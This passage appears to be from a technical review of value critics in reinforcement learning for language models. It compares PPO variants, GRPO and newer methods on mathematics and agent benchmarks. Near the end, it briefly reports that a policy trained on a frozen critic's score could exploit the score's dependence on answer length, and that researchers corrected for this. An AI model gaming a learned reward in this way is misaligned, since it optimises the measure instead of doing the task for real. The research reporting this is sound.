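The columns aren't comparable, because the VC-PPO figures come from runs with a different training recipe and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, appears to compare PPO at this limit with VC-PPO at twice the limit. At the higher limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO scored 38.9.

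The 29.4 in the table may not show what happens with both $\lambda$s at 0.95, because three of the four test scores for that run are identical to those of a run with both set to 1. With the critic's $\lambda$ at 1, setting the policy's $\lambda$ to 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 gave AIME scores of 34.3, 41.3, 41.9 and 29.4. At 1, the policy uses the critic only as a baseline, so the higher scores just below 1 suggest that the critic's estimates for later tokens were useful despite their errors.

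Pretraining the critic for longer didn't always help. Yuan and colleagues compared critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps. After the same amount of policy training, the AIME scores were 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1, and they suspect the drop came from overfitting. Partial versions of the same answer share a target and most of their text, so the critic may memorise the target for that answer instead of learning to evaluate it, as AlphaGo's value network did with games.

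VAPO also adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. Without the change, the score fell from 60 to 45. But the final reward still has a weight of only about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, in the advantage of the first token of a long answer. Early tokens get nearly all their credit from the critic's estimates, so the quality of those estimates matters as much as before.

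Both remedies give early states targets of their own, which reduces the need for transfer from finished to unfinished answers more than it improves that transfer. RUDDER claims that a critic can carry a correlation from the end to the beginning. This may still hold for language models, but the clearest test of it there produced a harmful bias, and developers gained most by training on observed outcomes instead.

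### Checking estimates in the middle of an answer

Language models make it easy to check a critic. A researcher can stop an answer at any point, let the model complete it many times, and count how often the completions succeed. With 128 completions, the standard error of this success rate is at most 0.044. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses such averages in place of a critic during training. The drawback is that checking one answer at nine evenly spaced points, with 128 completions at each, requires generating as much text as 576 full answers.

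In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this check to test whether a PPO critic's estimates respond when an answer goes right or wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. At five checkpoints, they collected eight answers to each of 64 prompts and compared the critic's estimates with sampled success rates at nine points in every answer. Between neighbouring points, the critic's estimate moved in the right direction 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

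One of the model's answers included the false statement that an equation had only one solution. The model's chance of success, estimated by sampling, fell by 0.992 at that step, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Sampling noise alone doesn't explain the poor result. In a separate test with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic was right 50.51 percent of the time. Leaving out changes that were small compared with the noise raised this only to 51.19 percent.

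A critic can be roughly right about a whole answer and still be wrong about each step, because the changes in value between steps are often smaller than the critic's errors. Such errors largely cancelled out in Tesauro's backgammon network, but apparently they do not in these language-model critics.

### Adding up the evidence

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic calculates its estimates. Their starting point is Bayes' rule. If $R = 1$ means that the answer will succeed, then

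$$\operatorname{logit} v^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} v^{\pi}(s_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}$$

where $\operatorname{logit} v = \log\frac{v}{1-v}$ is the logarithm of the odds. If the chance of success is 0.5 and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise from 1 to 2 and the chance rises to 0.67. If the following token is ten times as common in failed continuations, the odds fall to 0.2 and the chance to 0.17.

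The TPPO critic outputs one number per token and uses the running total as its estimate of the log-odds, whereas an ordinary critic estimates each value separately. Training still uses only the final outcome.

With this design, an update at a late token also changes the critic's estimates at earlier ones. In a simplified case where every token's number is a separate parameter, the totals after $t$ tokens and after all $T$ tokens have $t$ parameters in common. By the overlap rule, an update at the end that raises the final log-odds by 1 raises the log-odds at token $t$ by $t/T$, or by half at the midpoint. The update doesn't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, so if the last step of an answer is wrong, it also lowers the numbers for correct early steps, until updates from other answers with similar steps correct them. Wang and colleagues trained the critic on the final outcome at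 every token, so their results don't show the effect of this transfer alone.

With a fixed policy and the same loss function for both critics, the TPPO critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71 percent of the time, compared with 50.70 percent for a standard critic. For the clearer changes, the figures were 53.94 and 51.14 percent. The gains are small, and the TPPO critic is still unreliable at individual points.

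Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 45.9 over seven mathematics benchmarks when trained with TPPO, compared with 38.5 with GRPO, 37.6 with VAPO and 37.5 with PPO. VAPO scored only 0.1 points above PPO here and slightly below it on a smaller model, so its large lead in the original experiments may not carry over to other models and training settings.

TPPO's critic is only slightly better than PPO's, but its policy is much better. One reason may be that the critic's estimates always stay between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues report that the sign of the estimated advantage agreed with the sampled reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO than with PPO. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate. Since the reward is 0 or 1, the advantage can have the wrong sign only if the estimate is below 0 or above 1, unless some later step rescales the advantages. Bounding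 an ordinary critic in the same way and training it with the same loss improved PPO, but TPPO still performed better.

Wang and colleagues also tested the critics on AIME problems, which were not in the training set. The TPPO critic was more accurate than the PPO critic at every position they checked. On other unfamiliar material, such as science questions, they measured only the policy's answers, so those tests provide no direct evidence about the critic.

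### Critics that reason before they score

Judging whether a partial solution will work out might require trying to finish it, but an ordinary critic has to produce its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a single pass is too little computation. Results in complexity theory show that some value functions are as hard to calculate as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that a Transformer can't solve all such problems in one pass, however wide it is, but that it could if it wrote out enough intermediate steps. The argument is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems are this hard to evaluate.

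Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger critics were not consistently more accurate, and the results varied sharply with the seed. Bengio and colleagues had found that larger networks shared less between states. Shan and colleagues didn't measure sharing, but their results suggest that size alone is unlikely to make a critic better at judging unfinished text.

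GenAC is a critic built from a language model that writes a short analysis of the partial solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. It was first trained on examples from GPT-5 and then rewarded for scores close to the actual outcomes. Its prompt includes the policy model's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which model has to finish it. Even GPT-5 was a poor critic without this training, with a mean squared error of 0.129 when it had this information and 0.164 when it didn't. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051.

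Shan and colleagues then tested the critics on problems from other sources, which is the most direct evidence here about unfamiliar material:

| Problems | Difference from training problems | Error, ordinary critic | Error, GenAC critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Math500 | easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 | harder mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA | general science | 0.058 | 0.030 |

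The critic that reasons has a larger advantage on unfamiliar problems, but errors on different problem sets are hard to compare. The model usually fails on AIME, so a critic can achieve a low error there by predicting failure every time. Indeed, the ordinary critic has a lower error on AIME than on its own training problems.

GenAC was also better than the ordinary critic at choosing among possible next steps. With two candidates, GenAC picked the better one 71 percent of the time and the ordinary critic 60 percent. With eight, GenAC picked the best one 33 percent of the time and the ordinary critic 20 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Both comparisons tested the critics before policy training, so they don't show how accurate the rankings remain as the policy changes.

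Better estimates led to only slightly better policies. Across six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC averaged 51.90, compared with 50.39 for VC-PPO and 50.22 for GRPO. Each GenAC training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as an ordinary PPO step. Repeated runs confirmed that GenAC was ahead and that VC-PPO and GRPO were about equal. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and GRPO beat GenAC on AIME 2025.

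### Agents that act over many steps

Language-model agents search the web, call tools or carry out tasks in simulated homes, and the result may come only after many actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether PPO critics could rank alternative actions in ALFWorld, a household simulation, and WebShop, a shopping simulation. They sampled several actions from the same point in an episode, completed the episode several times after each, and compared the critic's ranking with each action's average result.

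The ranking became less accurate with distance from the end of the episode and was close to random for the most distant third of decisions. The critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its estimates account for, also fell with distance. This pattern would be expected if a critic learns late states well but fails to carry that knowledge back to earlier ones.

This is consistent with the AIME results, where the TPPO critic's error grew towards the end of an answer, because a critic's error and the share of variance it explains can both increase. Early in an episode, true values may differ by only about 0.05 from their average, so a critic with a typical error of 0.05 explains none of the variance and can be unable to tell good actions from bad. Near the end, most values are close to 0 or 1, and a critic with a typical error of 0.2 can still explain 84 percent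 of the variance.

Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts whether the agent will complete the task. The policy receives extra credit for actions that raise this prediction. The amount depends on how accurate recent predictions were, so an unreliable critic has less influence. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, the two outputs estimate the same quantity. Any benefit must then come from the different loss function or from the way SCALE combines the outputs.

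With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, SCALE completed 97.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.4 percent for PPO, 77.6 percent for GRPO and 94.5 percent for the best other methods. On WebShop, SCALE reached 83.8 percent and PPO 68.7. Tests with parts of the method removed, on two tool-use benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, show where the gains came from:

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
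|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |
| SCALE without the success output | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| SCALE with success credit from one step only | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| SCALE without success credit for the policy | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |

Without the success output, SCALE keeps about half of its lead over PPO. One possible source of this remaining lead is that all tokens in an action share the same advantage. Crediting an action only with the immediate change in predicted success worked worse than giving no success credit. This fits the finding that PPO critics often get the direction of single changes wrong. Adding up the changes over several steps made the same predictions useful.

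### Sampling where the critic may be wrong

A method can sample only where the critic most needs correction and rely on the critic elsewhere. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose history is too long for the model to read at once. Such agents regularly replace their history with a summary, and FOCUS can restart an episode from any point where this happens to see how else it might have ended.

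If the critic's estimate for a state is $V$ and $n$ continuations have an average result of $\bar G$, FOCUS uses

$$\tilde V = \frac{V + n\,\bar G}{1 + n}$$

so the critic's estimate counts as much as one continuation. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9. If one continuation fails, the estimate drops to 0.45, and if it succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.95. FOCUS then calculates how much another continuation would reduce the expected error. By its formula, a further sample is about 15 times as useful after the failure as after the success. The agent's policy learns from the difference between the corrected estimates at successive summaries, and the critic learns from the sampled results.

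FOCUS was compared mainly with GRPO and VinePPO, which have no learned critic. Each method used the same amount of generated text per training step. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires long searches through a collection of documents, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 55.4 percent of new questions correctly after training with FOCUS, 48.2 percent with GRPO and 46.6 percent with VinePPO. The 90 percent interval for the lead over GRPO runs from 2.4 to 12.1 points. On DeonticBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, FOCUS scored 56.5, GRPO 52.4 and VinePPO 49.4. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the lead on DeonticBench shrank to 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

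Choosing where to sample accounted for much of the gain. When Jiang and colleagues picked the restart points at random, the DeonticBench score was 52.7, about the same as with GRPO. They also ranked results on a code-search task by the critic's estimates and by sampled results, and the two rankings increasingly agreed during training. The test used only eight episodes at each checkpoint, but it shows that a critic for long tasks can improve when it gets direct evidence about intermediate states.

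### Training without a critic

Many developers have given up on critics altogether. The most popular alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each token in a correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each token in a wrong one an advantage of −0.58. It doesn't train a critic network, so it has no learned error that could spread from one state to another. Later experiments comparing GRPO with VC-PPO and VAPO show that it can also match methods with elaborate critic training.

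One explanation for why such crude credit works is cancellation. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so their tokens get +1 and the others get −1. A phrase that appears in every answer is pushed up as often as down, while a step that appears in three correct answers and one wrong one gets a net push of +2. The model can thus learn which steps matter even though GRPO never evaluates individual steps. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) tests a version of this idea by forcing the model to write a particular token, letting it continue, and comparing the average reward with that of alternative tokens. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely scored higher on this comparison than those it had made less likely, and the gap grew with repeated updates on the same answers.

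Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) offer a more mathematical explanation in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. In control theory, a costate measures how much the total future reward would change if the current state changed slightly. They show that if text generation were a smooth process with added noise, the backward pass that calculates the policy update would also carry costates from later states to earlier ones. On average these costates equal the gradient of the value function, so the update contains information about value without a separate critic. Because real tokens are discrete, the result is only approximate for them, with an error that depends on the policy's randomness and on the effect of sampling.

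They count PPO among the critic-free methods, although it normally has a critic, so their explanation isn't specific to GRPO. The explanation also doesn't imply that a critic would be superfluous, because it concerns the information in an average update, while a critic is mainly meant to reduce the noise in individual updates.

Some methods fall between these approaches and assign finer credit without a separate critic. GiGPO, for example, compares the actions an agent took each time it returned to the same state. In Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, GiGPO scored 90.8 percent and PPO scored 80.4 percent. But GiGPO needs states that recur, which are rare when a model writes a long proof. *VIMPO* (2026) derives a value function from the policy and trains it to agree with the final reward, which gives credit to individual tokens without a second network.

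### What a critic could add on long tasks

For the first tokens of an answer, the average reward of a group of answers sampled from the same prompt is a good baseline, because the chance of success is still close to what it was at the prompt. Replacing this average with a perfect critic's estimate would reduce the noise very little if the policy were still trained on the final reward. The benefit comes from using the critic's estimate after an action in place of that reward.

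Suppose an agent's early decision raises its chance of success from 45 to 55 percent. Detecting this difference at two standard errors from final results alone takes about 200 episodes with each choice. An accurate critic would show it immediately. In a long task, where every episode takes a lot of computation and includes many such decisions, the critic could save far more computation than its training uses.

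A critic also lets a model learn from one episode per task. GRPO can't do this because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so the advantage of a single episode is always zero. Sampling groups can be especially slow for agents, since training may have to wait for the slowest episode. With one answer per prompt, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score from 41.2 to 64.1 using TPPO, compared with 54.0 using PPO.

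A good critic might replace the reward for a time. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the researchers froze a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics and continued to train the policy with the critic's calibrated estimate as the only reward. The estimates were accurate enough for this over the later part of an answer, not just at the last token. But they also depended on the answer's length, which the policy could exploit, so the researchers had to correct for length and reduce the score to pass or fail.

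That result concerns the later part of an answer, where the final reward is near and a critic saves the least. A critic would save the most on decisions far from the end, which Liu and colleagues' PPO critics ranked almost at random.
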